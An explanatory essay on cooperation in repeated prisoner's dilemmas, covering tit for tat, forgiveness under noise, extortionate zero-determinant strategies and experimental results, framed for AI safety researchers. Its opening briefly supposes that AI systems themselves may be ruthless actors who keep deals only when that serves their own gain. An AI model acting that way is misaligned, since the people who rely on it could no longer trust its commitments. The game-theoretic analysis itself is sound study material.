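# Cooperating with ruthless actors in repeated games, and what it means for AI safety researchers

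## Why can it pay to cooperate with someone who cares only about their own gain?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. Its theory of repeated games covers parties who meet again and again, so each can respond later to what the other does now. The best-known result of this theory is that such parties can cooperate for purely selfish reasons. They do not have to like or trust each other, as long as each would lose more later by cheating than it would gain now. This matters to anyone dealing with a ruthless actor, meaning one who does whatever increases its own gain or its lead over others, and who keeps promises or deals fairly only when that serves its aim. AI safety researchers, who work on keeping powerful AI systems from doing harm, may meet such actors among the companies that build those systems, and perhaps among the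 systems themselves.

### A single round

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess and let the other serve the sentence. Each cell below gives your payoff first and the other player's second.

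| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator, 5), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector, 0). If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So defecting is better whatever the other player does. The other player can reason the same way, and you both end up with 1 when you could each have had 3.

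Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the example of two industrial countries with barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain if both removed their barriers, but each does better by keeping its own, whatever the other does. In a single round, goodwill on one side doesn't help, because a country that drops its barriers alone gets the worst terms.

### What repetition changes

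Now suppose that after every round, the same two players meet again with a fixed probability d, called the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − d), so at d = 0.9 they can expect ten rounds in all. The same d can also represent patience, because a player who values next round's points at 90% of this round's makes the same calculation as one who expects a 10% chance that the game will stop after each round.

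Suppose the other side plays tit for tat, which means that it cooperates in the first round and from then on copies your last move. You care about nothing except your own total. If you always cooperate, you collect 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). If you always defect, you collect 5 once and then 1 in every later round, because tit for tat now defects as well. That adds up to 5 + d/(1 − d). Permanent defection does not pay when

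3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 1/2. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

A cleverer cheat defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It takes 5 now. In the next round it cooperates while tit for tat retaliates, so it gets 0. After that both cooperate again, exactly as if nothing had happened, which means that only two rounds need comparing: 5 + 0 for the cheat against 3 + 3d for the player who stayed honest. The single defection does not pay when d is at least 2/3, or (T − R)/(R − S). Here are the expected totals against tit for tat at three values of d:

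| d | Always cooperate | Defect once, then cooperate | Defect every other round | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 14.0 |

At d = 0.6, a selfish player facing tit for tat does worse by always defecting than by cooperating, but can still gain by defecting occasionally. That gain disappears once d reaches 2/3, which is not a demanding threshold, since it corresponds to an expected three rounds. A harsher rule, GRIM, answers one defection by defecting forever. Under GRIM, d = 1/2 is enough to deter betrayal, but a single misread move ends cooperation for good.

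In general, the threshold is what the cheat gains at once, divided by that gain plus what the cheat loses in each later round, so cooperation needs more patience when a single betrayal gains more. In the prisoner's dilemma the gain and the loss are both 2, which gives 1/2. *War and Peace*, Aumann's Nobel lecture (2005), has a more lopsided example. Every year Rowena either divides evenly, so that she and Colin get 10 each, or grabs 100 and leaves him 1. Colin can punish her, which leaves both with nothing. If he threatens to punish forever after the first grab, Rowena has to weigh 90 extra now against 10 lost in every later year, and she holds back only if d is at least 90/(90 + 10), or 0.9.

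All this assumes that neither side knows which round will be the last. If both know, neither has a reason to cooperate in the final round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

Real people respond to d. In *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, Dal Bó ran laboratory prisoner's dilemmas that stopped at random, and found strong evidence that people cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled many such experiments and found that cooperation is more likely where it can be an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own plan. But even when d is high enough for such an equilibrium, a significant share of subjects defect throughout, according to *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study of people playing against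 robots.

Axelrod's main example from outside the laboratory is the "live and let live" system on the western front in the First World War. Soldiers often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did too, even though this broke their commanders' orders. In the summer of 1915, one soldier remarked that it would be easy to shell the road that brought up the enemy's rations, but pointless because the enemy would do the same. Axelrod argues that this restraint was possible because the same small units faced each other for long periods, so a unit that broke the understanding would suffer for it. A case picked to illustrate a theory should be treated with caution, but this one suggests that cooperation can arise with very little goodwill.

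### Many outcomes can be stable, including unfair ones

Repetition can sustain other outcomes besides cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure an average of at least 1 per round by defecting throughout. According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce, and that gives each player more than they could secure alone, can result from an equilibrium of the repeated game. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved this in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* for any two-player game in which the players discount the future. The punishments in their proof are credible, meaning that a player who has to punish also does best by doing so.

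A stable outcome can be very unfair. Suppose that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Colin cooperates in every round, while Rowena cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. Rowena averages 4 a round and Colin 1.5. Colin would prefer the 3 he would get from mutual cooperation, but if he breaks the pattern he gets only 1 in every later round, so he does best to keep to it once d is above about 0.85. This is exploitation, meaning a lasting pattern in which one side gains more than mutual cooperation would give it because the other keeps cooperating. Patience makes this possible, just as it makes mutual cooperation possible. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so theory alone doesn't guarantee that the players will cooperate, or that the outcome will be fair if they do.

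### Axelrod's tournaments

The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* notes that the folk theorem shows that players can sustain cooperation, but not how. Around 1980 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied that question experimentally. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each of the 14 entries played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the average score over all matches decided the ranking. Tit for tat, one of the simplest programs possible, came first.

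Axelrod then published the results and ran a larger tournament with 63 strategies, whose designers could all study those results. They no longer knew how long a match would last. Each pair played five matches of between 63 and 308 rounds. Tit for tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport had entered, won again.

Tit for tat can do well in a tournament even though it can never outscore the player it faces. It defects only in response to a defection, so the other player has always defected either as often or once more. Each one-sided defection shifts the gap between their scores by 5 points, so tit for tat finishes each match either level or 5 points behind. Over 151 rounds, a program that always defects beats tit for tat by 155 to 150, while two copies of tit for tat score 453 each. The constant defector wins its match but scores only about a third as much as each cooperator, and a tournament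 counts total points rather than matches won.

Axelrod traced tit for tat's success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates at once, it returns to cooperating when the other side does, and its pattern is easy to recognise. In the first tournament, the eight programs that never defected first took the top eight places.

Tit for tat may not do as well against other opponents. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving program code to run again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs. A more elaborate relative of it, by Otto Borufsen, won 31%, so it might well have won Axelrod's tournament with different random numbers. They also found that the original field was especially favourable to tit for tat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,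 tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty in a rerun with new entries, held for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book. No strategy is best against every kind of opponent, so it matters what kind of ruthless actor one is dealing with. For example, the best program always defects against opponents who ignore its past moves, but never defects against opponents who never forgive a defection.

### Four kinds of ruthless actor

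The patient self-interested actor wants the highest total for itself and can wait for it. The calculations above describe this actor, which is the easiest type to cooperate with. Against tit for tat with d above 2/3, its best plan is to cooperate in every round. In Axelrod's example, diamond dealers exchange goods worth millions on a handshake because they know they will deal with each other again. Such an actor needs a prompt and predictable response from you. Axelrod began the project believing that one should be slow to anger and ended it believing the opposite. If you notice a defection one round late, a permanent defector collects 5 twice before you respond, and the d needed to deter permanent defection rises from 1/2 to about 0.71.

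An impatient actor also wants a high total, but it gives the future too little weight for threats about the future to work. It may need money this month, or expect to be able to do without you soon. Sterner warnings won't help, because a punishment that already lasts forever cannot get longer, but you can change the game. Splitting a large deal into instalments, so that a single betrayal brings in 4 instead of 5, lowers both thresholds to 1/3. Meeting more often also helps. Someone who values next year at half of this year has a d of 0.5 in a yearly game, which is too low for tit for tat, but about 0.84 in a quarterly game with the same payoffs. If neither change is possible, it is sensible to cooperate only where the other side has to deliver first or an outside party can enforce the deal.

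Extorters cooperate only as often as needed to keep you cooperating. They aim for an unequal equilibrium like the one between Rowena and Colin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* lists one such rule, under which the extorter's gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always twice yours, so if you average 2, the extorter averages 3. Raising d doesn't help, because the extorter is already patient and you still do better than under mutual defection. The remedy, if there is one, is to be willing to give up some of your own gain so that the extorter no longer benefits from taking the larger share.

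Some actors care only about being ahead of the other player, so the payoffs in the table don't reflect what they want. The difference between the players' scores is 0 if both cooperate or both defect, and 5 in the defector's favor if only one defects. Such an actor is therefore indifferent between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and no value of d makes it cooperate. Most real rivals presumably care about both their own score and their lead. Suppose an actor values each point of lead at w times a point of its own. The temptation then becomes 5 + 5w and the sucker's payoff −5w, and the threshold for a single defection rises from 2/3 to (2 + 5w)/(3 + 5w). At w = 1 it is 7/8, and it approaches 1 as w grows. Appeals to mutual benefit don't work on an actor that cares only about its lead. Tit for tat limits the damage, since it never falls more than 5 points behind however long the game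 lasts, but any further protection has to come from outside enforcement or from not giving the rival anything it could turn into a lead.

Often you cannot tell in advance which of these you have met. Suppose the other side will either play tit for tat or always defect, and d is 0.9. Playing tit for tat earns you 30 points against a reciprocator and 9 against a defector, while always defecting earns 14 and 10. Tit for tat therefore gains 16 points if the other side reciprocates and loses 1 if it doesn't, so opening with cooperation is the better choice if the chance of reciprocation is above 1 in 17, about 6%. This is a strong argument for cooperating first, even with people you have good reason to distrust, but it depends on the first betrayal doing only limited damage. If the sucker's payoff is −100, the chance of reciprocation has to be at least 86%.

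## Where does tit for tat break down?

The calculations so far assume that players always make the moves they intend and read each other's moves correctly. In practice, a storm can delay a shipment, or an inspector can mistake a harmless change for a breach. Game theorists call such errors noise. Tit for tat performs poorly when there is noise, and a ruthless actor can exploit the obvious remedy, forgiveness.

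### The echo of one mistake

Suppose Rowena and Colin both play tit for tat, and in round 2 Rowena defects by accident.

| Round | Rowena | Colin | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | defects by accident | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

In round 3 Colin copies Rowena's defection from round 2, while she copies his cooperation. They swap roles in round 4 and in every round after that. Each now averages 2.5 a round instead of 3, although neither wanted a fight. Much the same happens if Rowena cooperated in round 2 and Colin misread her move, because he retaliates and she then responds in kind.

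Only another mistake can break the pattern. If the player due to defect cooperates by accident, both have cooperated that round, and they go back to cooperating. But if the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both have defected, and they keep defecting until one of them makes another mistake.

If every move has the same small chance of going wrong, a round between two tit-for-tat players can end in four ways: both cooperate, both defect, only Rowena defects, or only Colin does. Each player copies the other's last move, so without errors each outcome leads to exactly one outcome and follows from exactly one. Errors are as likely to turn cooperation into defection as the reverse, so they don't favour any outcome either. In the long run, each outcome occurs in a quarter of the rounds, and each player averages (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25.

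The error rate doesn't change that result, only how fast the average falls. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, the two players can expect about 2.90 each in the tenth round, but only 2.58 in the fiftieth and 2.38 in the hundredth. So noise does the most damage in long relationships, where tit for tat otherwise works best.

In 1985, Per Molander showed that noise lowers the average score of two tit-for-tat players to 2.25, the same as if both tossed a coin before every move. *Another side of Tit For Tat* (Glynatsi, 2017) confirmed this by simulating 500-round matches at many error rates.

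GRIM, which never forgives, does even worse. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) proves that if players are patient enough and mistakes rare enough, even a very small group using a version of GRIM that overlooks defections in the first round can spread through a population of GRIM players. Such a group can also spread through a population that always defects.

### How much forgiveness is safe?

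Generous tit for tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but forgives a defection with a fixed probability g. When both players use it with g = 1/3, an accidental defection and the retaliation that follows total three defections on average. Under ordinary tit for tat, the retaliation continues until another accident stops it.

A ruthless partner will notice that some defections now go unpunished. Suppose the partner is very patient, defects once, and then returns to cooperating. The partner gains T − R, or 2, from the defection. In the next round you retaliate with probability 1 − g, which lowers the partner's payoff by R − S, or 3. The partner has no net gain from defecting as long as 2 ≤ 3(1 − g), so g can be at most 1/3.

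Next suppose the partner defects in every round. You forgive a share g of those defections, so the partner averages 5g + 1(1 − g), or 1 + 4g. That stays at or below the 3 available from cooperation as long as g is at most 1/2. Putting the two conditions together gives the usual limit on forgiveness:

g = min(1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)) = min(1/3, 1/2) = 1/3.

The first term guards against occasional defection and the second against constant defection. When g is between 1/3 and 1/2, a partner does worse by always defecting than by always cooperating, but does better than either by defecting every other round. At g = 0.4, alternating scores an average of 3.1 a round, compared with 3 for always cooperating. Timmermans (2021) concludes in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* that constant defection is the best way to exploit generous tit for tat. That is right for the payoffs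 he uses, where the two limits coincide, but with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, alternating scores more than constant defection until g reaches 0.6.

The limit on forgiveness also depends on how much cooperation is worth. If mutual cooperation scored 2.5 instead of 3, the first term would be zero and any forgiveness would invite defection. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studied a version of the game where players take turns to move. It likewise found that noise makes forgiveness essential, but that others can exploit forgiveness when cooperation isn't valuable enough, and that forgiveness fails in a population dominated by exploiters. Impatience also lowers the limit. With continuation probability d, the first condition becomes g ≤ 1 − 2/(3d), which gives 0.26 at d = 0.9 and 0.11 at d = 0.75. At d = 2/3, where tit for tat only just deters a single defection, there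 is no room for forgiveness.

If you stay within the limit, a partner who cares only about its own total does best by cooperating. That doesn't protect you from a partner who defects anyway, whether from impatience, stubbornness or a desire to outscore you. The table shows the payoffs for different values of g, first between two players who use the same rule and err in 1% of their moves, and then against a constant defector without noise.

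| g | Each of two such players | You, against a constant defector | The constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit for tat) | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 1/2 | 2.98 | 0.50 | 3.00 |

At g = 1/3, you lose a third of a point per round compared with tit for tat. If the other side is a rival, the gap between your score and theirs matters more. With tit for tat that gap stays at 5 points, but at g = 1/3 it grows by 1.67 points every round.

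The table also suggests that the limit is a poor default. Forgiving one defection in ten recovers most of the payoff lost to the echo and gives up very little against a defector. Timmermans likewise finds that even slight forgiveness greatly improves results when noise is low. More forgiveness is worthwhile when errors are common. If 5% of moves go wrong, two players get 2.67 each with g = 0.1 and 2.86 each with g = 1/3.

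Forgiveness also has to be hard to predict. Tit for two tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it forgives every isolated one. A partner who defects every other round never triggers it, and averages 4 a round while you get 1.5. That is the same split as in the unfair equilibrium between Rowena and Colin, except that here Colin has brought it on himself by his choice of rule. (Some rules recover from mistakes without letting the other side come out ahead, but they need to remember more than the last move.)

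### Win-stay lose-shift

Win-stay lose-shift also stops the echo. A player using it repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0, so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round.

If Rowena and Colin both use this rule and Rowena defects by accident, she gets 5 and he gets 0. She then defects again, and he switches to defecting. Both get 1, so both switch back to cooperating two rounds after the accident. With a 1% error rate, each averages about 2.95 per round.

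Win-stay lose-shift does badly against a constant defector. You cooperate and get 0, switch to defecting and get 1, then switch back and get 0 again, so you average 0.5. The defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, exactly what it would get from cooperating. Since the 5 comes first, constant defection is slightly better than cooperation at any d below 1. With these payoffs, win-stay lose-shift therefore gives a ruthless partner no reason to cooperate, however patient that partner is. It can work as a deterrent only where T + P is less than 2R, so cooperation has to be worth more than it is here.

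### Drift towards unconditional cooperation

Tit for tat has a further weakness that appears only in groups. If everyone in a population plays tit for tat without mistakes, members who switch to cooperating unconditionally still score 3 a round like everyone else, because nobody defects. Selection doesn't favor either strategy, so the share of unconditional cooperators can grow by chance.

Defectors can move in once the share of unconditional cooperators, u, has grown large enough. In a long game, a newly arrived defector averages 5 points per round against unconditional cooperators and about 1 against tit for tat, for an overall average of about 1 + 4u. Everyone else averages about 3, so defectors do better once u passes 1/2. At d = 0.9, the defector's first-round gain against tit for tat counts for more, and the threshold falls to about 44%.

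When players sometimes defect by mistake, unconditional cooperation spreads more than it would by chance. Two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating against each other after a mistake, but an unconditional cooperator does not retaliate, so the conflict ends. Timmermans argues that tit for tat would still prevail if defectors entered such a mixed population, since it does well against both of the other types. That may be true in the long run, but the defectors would exploit the unconditional cooperators in the meantime. A group that has not met a cheat for years may come to see its checks as a waste of effort, and it cannot tell from its good results whether it still needs them.

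### Computer tournaments since Axelrod

Much larger tournaments since Axelrod's have tested these rules with the same payoffs. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament of 176 strategies, with matches of 200 rounds, that was repeated 50,000 times. Tit for tat never won. The top 11 places went to strategies that the researchers had trained by machine learning against a large collection of opponents. This training gave them a considerable advantage, because many of those opponents were also in the tournament. The best of them never defected first against other strong strategies and settled into mutual cooperation with them, but learned to retaliate quickly against weaker ones. The program that always defects beat about 162 of its 175 opponents but did not make the top 15 by score.

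When the researchers made 5% of moves go wrong, the best average score fell from 2.96 to 2.57. The winner was DBS, a program built to tell accidents from deliberate defections.

In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 11,400 trials. In each, they drew a random number of strategies from a library of 195 and ran four tournaments: a standard one, one with noise, one whose matches could end after any round, and one with both noise and random endings. Their main results on noise and random endings use only tournaments in which the probability of an error or an ending was at most 10%. No strategy did well everywhere, and tit for tat did not reach the top 15 in any of the four types of tournament.

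Glynatsi and colleagues also looked at how often strategies cooperated right after the other side defected. More forgiving strategies tended to rank lower in every type of tournament. In their statistical model, going from never forgiving to always forgiving lowers a strategy by about 30% of the ranking in standard tournaments and 41% in those with random endings, but only 6% in those with noise. This agrees with the calculations above, where forgiveness helps most when mistakes are common and least when the relationship may end soon.

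Tournament winners typically forgave around half the time, which is more than the limit of 1/3. The limit can still hold, because it assumes an opponent that looks for the most profitable way to exploit you, and few programs in the library do that. Many winners also use a longer history to decide which opponents to forgive. Winners tended to cooperate about as often as the average program in their field. Tit for tat comes close to that average by copying its opponents' moves, which may explain its early success.

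### How people play

Unlike a program that follows its designer's rules, people have to learn how to play, and the length of the relationship affects them much more once they have some experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey covers 15 experiments without noise, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. For one set of payoffs, they estimate that raising d from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62% among people playing their first repeated game. By their fifteenth game, each with a new partner, the same change in d increases it from 20% to 81%. People were also 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, and about 6 points more likely if the previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of 5.

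In experiments, people also wanted a margin of safety. Cooperation was common only where it was still the better choice for someone quite unsure what the other player would do. One test is whether GRIM scores higher than constant defection when the partner is equally likely to be using either. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this raises the required d from 0.5 to 0.6. By the seventh game, 56% of subjects opened with cooperation in the experiments that met this condition, against 16% in the others, so meeting it made cooperation more common but did not guarantee it.

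Altruism seems to explain little of the cooperation in these experiments. In games where cooperation can be an equilibrium, the survey found no robust link between cooperation and altruism, gender, patience or attitude to risk. In one experiment it covers, subjects could choose a different move for the last round, and they cooperated less in that round. Most of the cooperation therefore looks like the self-interested kind that a ruthless actor could also offer.

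The most informative experiment on noise is Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). In it, 384 people played repeated games with d = 7/8, and in most sessions the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players saw the resulting move but not the one their partner had intended, so they could not tell an accident from a betrayal. Cooperating meant paying a cost to give the partner a benefit 1.5 to 4 times as large, depending on the session.

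The researchers measured leniency (cooperating again right after a partner's first defection) and forgiveness (going back to cooperation after punishing). With a benefit of four times the cost, leniency rose from 42% of responses without noise to 66% with it, and forgiveness rose from 19% to 32%. Forgiveness also rose with the benefit of cooperation, from 15% at the lowest benefit to 32% at the highest. The limit on g rises with the benefit too, from 1/3 at the lowest to 3/4 at the highest for a very patient player without noise.

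Leniency paid off, but only where cooperation was valuable. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people were using and then simulated what each would earn against that mixture, in points per game:

| Strategy | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | Benefit 4 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for two tats | 1.5 | 29.7 |
| Tit for tat | 2.4 | 29.0 |
| GRIM | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Always defect | 3.7 | 21.0 |

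In the sessions with the highest benefit, an estimated 23% of people still defected throughout. The researchers suggest that such players rarely try cooperation, so they never find out what it would earn them. No one appeared to use win-stay lose-shift, which would have done poorly against this mix of strategies. According to the replication database FORRT, Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in 2016. Dal Bó and Fréchette also see the shift towards leniency and forgiveness in other experiments where players get unreliable information about each other's moves.

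Tit for two tats did well partly because nobody was looking for its weakness, so these results are weaker evidence of how leniency fares against someone who sets out to exploit it. Where the benefit was four times the cost, simulations showed that defecting in the first round and then playing tit for two tats would have earned 0.2% more than the best strategy in use, but the researchers found no sign that anyone in those sessions did this. Where the benefit was twice the cost, the best exploitative strategy would have earned about 5% more than the best cooperative one, and again nobody seemed to use it.

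## How can someone exploit a partner while still cooperating much of the time?

A player who looks for weaknesses in a partner's play can exploit much more than excessive forgiveness. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma, one player can force this relation between the two average payoffs, whatever the other player does:

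own payoff − 1 = x × (other's payoff − 1).

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and a player's surplus is the amount by which their average payoff exceeds it. The first player chooses x. At x = 1 the two surpluses are equal, as they are under tit for tat. A larger x makes the first player an extorter, like the earlier one whose gain was always twice yours (x = 2).

To do this, the extorter only needs a memory-one strategy, which sets the chance of cooperating based only on the last round's outcome. In Press and Dyson's example, x is 3. The extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the partner defected, 7/26 after only the extorter defected, and 0 after mutual defection. The extorter can look fairly lenient because it cooperates half the time after the partner alone defects.

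### How the extorter controls the split

In a long game, any player switches from cooperating to defecting about as often as they switch back. The two counts can differ by at most one, because a player who has switched to defection must return to cooperation before switching again. The extorter uses this by making the chance of each switch depend on the last round's payoffs.

| Last round | Extorter's surplus | Partner's surplus | Extorter's minus 3 times partner's | Extorter's next move |
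|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | Switches to defecting with probability 4/26 |
| Only the partner defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | Switches to defecting with probability 13/26 |
| Only the extorter defected | 4 | −1 | 7 | Switches to cooperating with probability 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keeps defecting |

The numbers in the fourth column match the switching probabilities. Switches in the two directions balance out, so these numbers average zero over the game, which means the extorter's average surplus is three times the partner's. The partner can change how often each outcome occurs, but not this ratio. *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) proves the result in general form. Press and Dyson's proof sets a determinant, a quantity from matrix algebra, to zero, so they named these rules zero-determinant strategies.

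A longer memory doesn't help the partner. Press and Dyson proved that whatever a partner with a longer memory does, some memory-one strategy would give the same result. Extortion can also work in a game that doesn't last forever. By the formula in *Partners or rivals?*, an extorter with x = 3 can force the same relation between expected payoffs whenever d is at least 9/13, or about 0.69, by opening with a defection and adjusting the probabilities. Tit for tat deters a single defection only if d is at least 2/3, so a relationship long enough for reciprocity is usually long enough for extortion too.

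Other zero-determinant strategies fix the partner's average payoff, at any value from 1 to 3. For example, if you cooperate with probability 2/3 after mutual cooperation or after you alone defect, with probability 1/3 after mutual defection, and never after your partner alone defects, your partner averages exactly 2, whatever they do. Press recalls in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012) that he found such strategies by accident. His computer search kept crashing because he had assumed that players can always affect their own scores.

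### Why an adapting partner gives in

If you face the extorter with x = 3 and cooperate at random in a fixed share of rounds, the long-run averages are as follows.

| You cooperate in | The extorter cooperates in | Your average | The extorter's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| no rounds | no rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 of rounds | 19% | 1.36 | 2.08 |
| 2/3 of rounds | 40% | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| all rounds | 64% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

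The more you cooperate, the more you score, so if you try small changes and keep the ones that raise your score, you will drift towards cooperating all the time. For every point you gain, the extorter gains three. Press and Dyson simulated a partner who learns like this against an extorter with x = 5. In every run, the partner ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 a round while the extorter scored 3.94. They did not prove that this must happen, but *Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) reports that Chen and Zinger later proved that a path to the extorter's maximum always exists.

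The extorter has to show some restraint. As x grows, the extorter's best possible average approaches 4.33 and the partner's approaches 1, which leaves the partner almost no reason to cooperate. The extorter also has to keep cooperating some of the time, even once the partner cooperates in every round. Always defecting would then earn it 5 a round, but only until the partner learned to defect as well.

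The table also shows that the extorter earns more than the 3 it could have had from fair cooperation only if you cooperate in more than two thirds of rounds.

### Where extortion fails

Tit for tat does not give in, because it does not adjust its play to raise its score. Against an extorter, it ends up in permanent mutual defection, since neither player cooperates after a round in which both defected. With the example strategy, this happens after about nine rounds on average if both open with cooperation. The tit-for-tat player then gets 1 point a round instead of the 1.91 it could get by giving in, and the extorter gets 1 instead of 3.73.

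Two extorters do just as badly against each other. If each one's surplus has to be three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Shulman, 2012) describes a tournament of about 20 strategies that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran soon after the discovery. An extorter with x = 2 won more matches than any program except the constant defector, but it came second to last on points, ahead of only the constant defector.

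Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, simulated populations in which players copy those who earn more and occasionally try a random new strategy. Selection favored extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer, where beating one opponent noticeably improves a player's standing in the group. In larger populations, successful extorters increasingly meet each other, which limits how far extortion can spread. Extorters can still help cooperation get started. An extorter and a constant defector earn the same against each other, so extorters can replace defectors by chance, and more cooperative strategies can then replace the extorters.

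The result changes if extorters and their partners belong to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extorters never meet each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund modelled a host species and the microbes living in it. When the microbes adapted faster, the hosts came to extort the microbes and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. Adapting quickly is a disadvantage here because the faster side adjusts to the strategy that the slower side keeps using.

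In a single large population, the most successful zero-determinant strategies are generous ones. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who measure gains and losses from the mutual-cooperation payoff instead of the mutual-defection payoff. When cooperation is incomplete, such a player accepts a larger loss than the partner, for example twice as large. Two generous players cooperate fully, so generous strategies do well as they become common. Stewart and Plotkin proved that when selection is weak, no other strategy has a selective advantage in a large population of such players, provided that each accepts no more than about twice the partner's loss. In their simulations, all but very small populations spent over 100 times as long near these strategies as chance would predict.

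Noise also weakens extortion. Hao and colleagues found that when players sometimes misread each other's moves, an extorter can no longer be sure of scoring more than its partner. It can only ensure that whenever the partner's average payoff rises, its own rises by more.

### Do people give in?

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested whether people behave like the adapting partner. They had 60 German students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against or how long the game would last. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, which are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 in units of ten cents. Some students faced an extorter with x = 3 or x = 1.5. The others faced a generous program that accepted 3 or 1.5 times the student's loss. Against all four programs, students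 could expect to earn the most by always cooperating.

The students cooperated in 68% of rounds with the generous programs but in only 34% with the extorters. As the theory predicts, the extorters outscored their partners, but they averaged less than the generous programs did (1.92 versus 2.37 at x = 3, and 2.08 versus 2.35 at x = 1.5). In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated.

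For every ten percentage points by which students reduced their cooperation with the stronger extorter, they lost about 0.11 points a round and the extorter lost 0.29. Those paired with this extorter earned an average of €7.65 from the game but would have earned about €11 by cooperating fully. More than half of all participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the test with 256 students in China, using the same two stronger programs. They varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether students knew they were playing a fixed computer program. When students did not know, the generous program earned more than the extortionate one at both lengths, and cooperation with the extortionate program declined over the 500 rounds. When students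 knew and played 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same.

When students knew and had 500 rounds, the extorter earned more than the generous program, averaging 2.94 a round compared with 2.26. Students cooperated with the extorter in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. In the last 60 rounds it averaged 3.13, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The generous program did poorly partly because students cooperated with it in only 65% of rounds, about as often as with the extorter.

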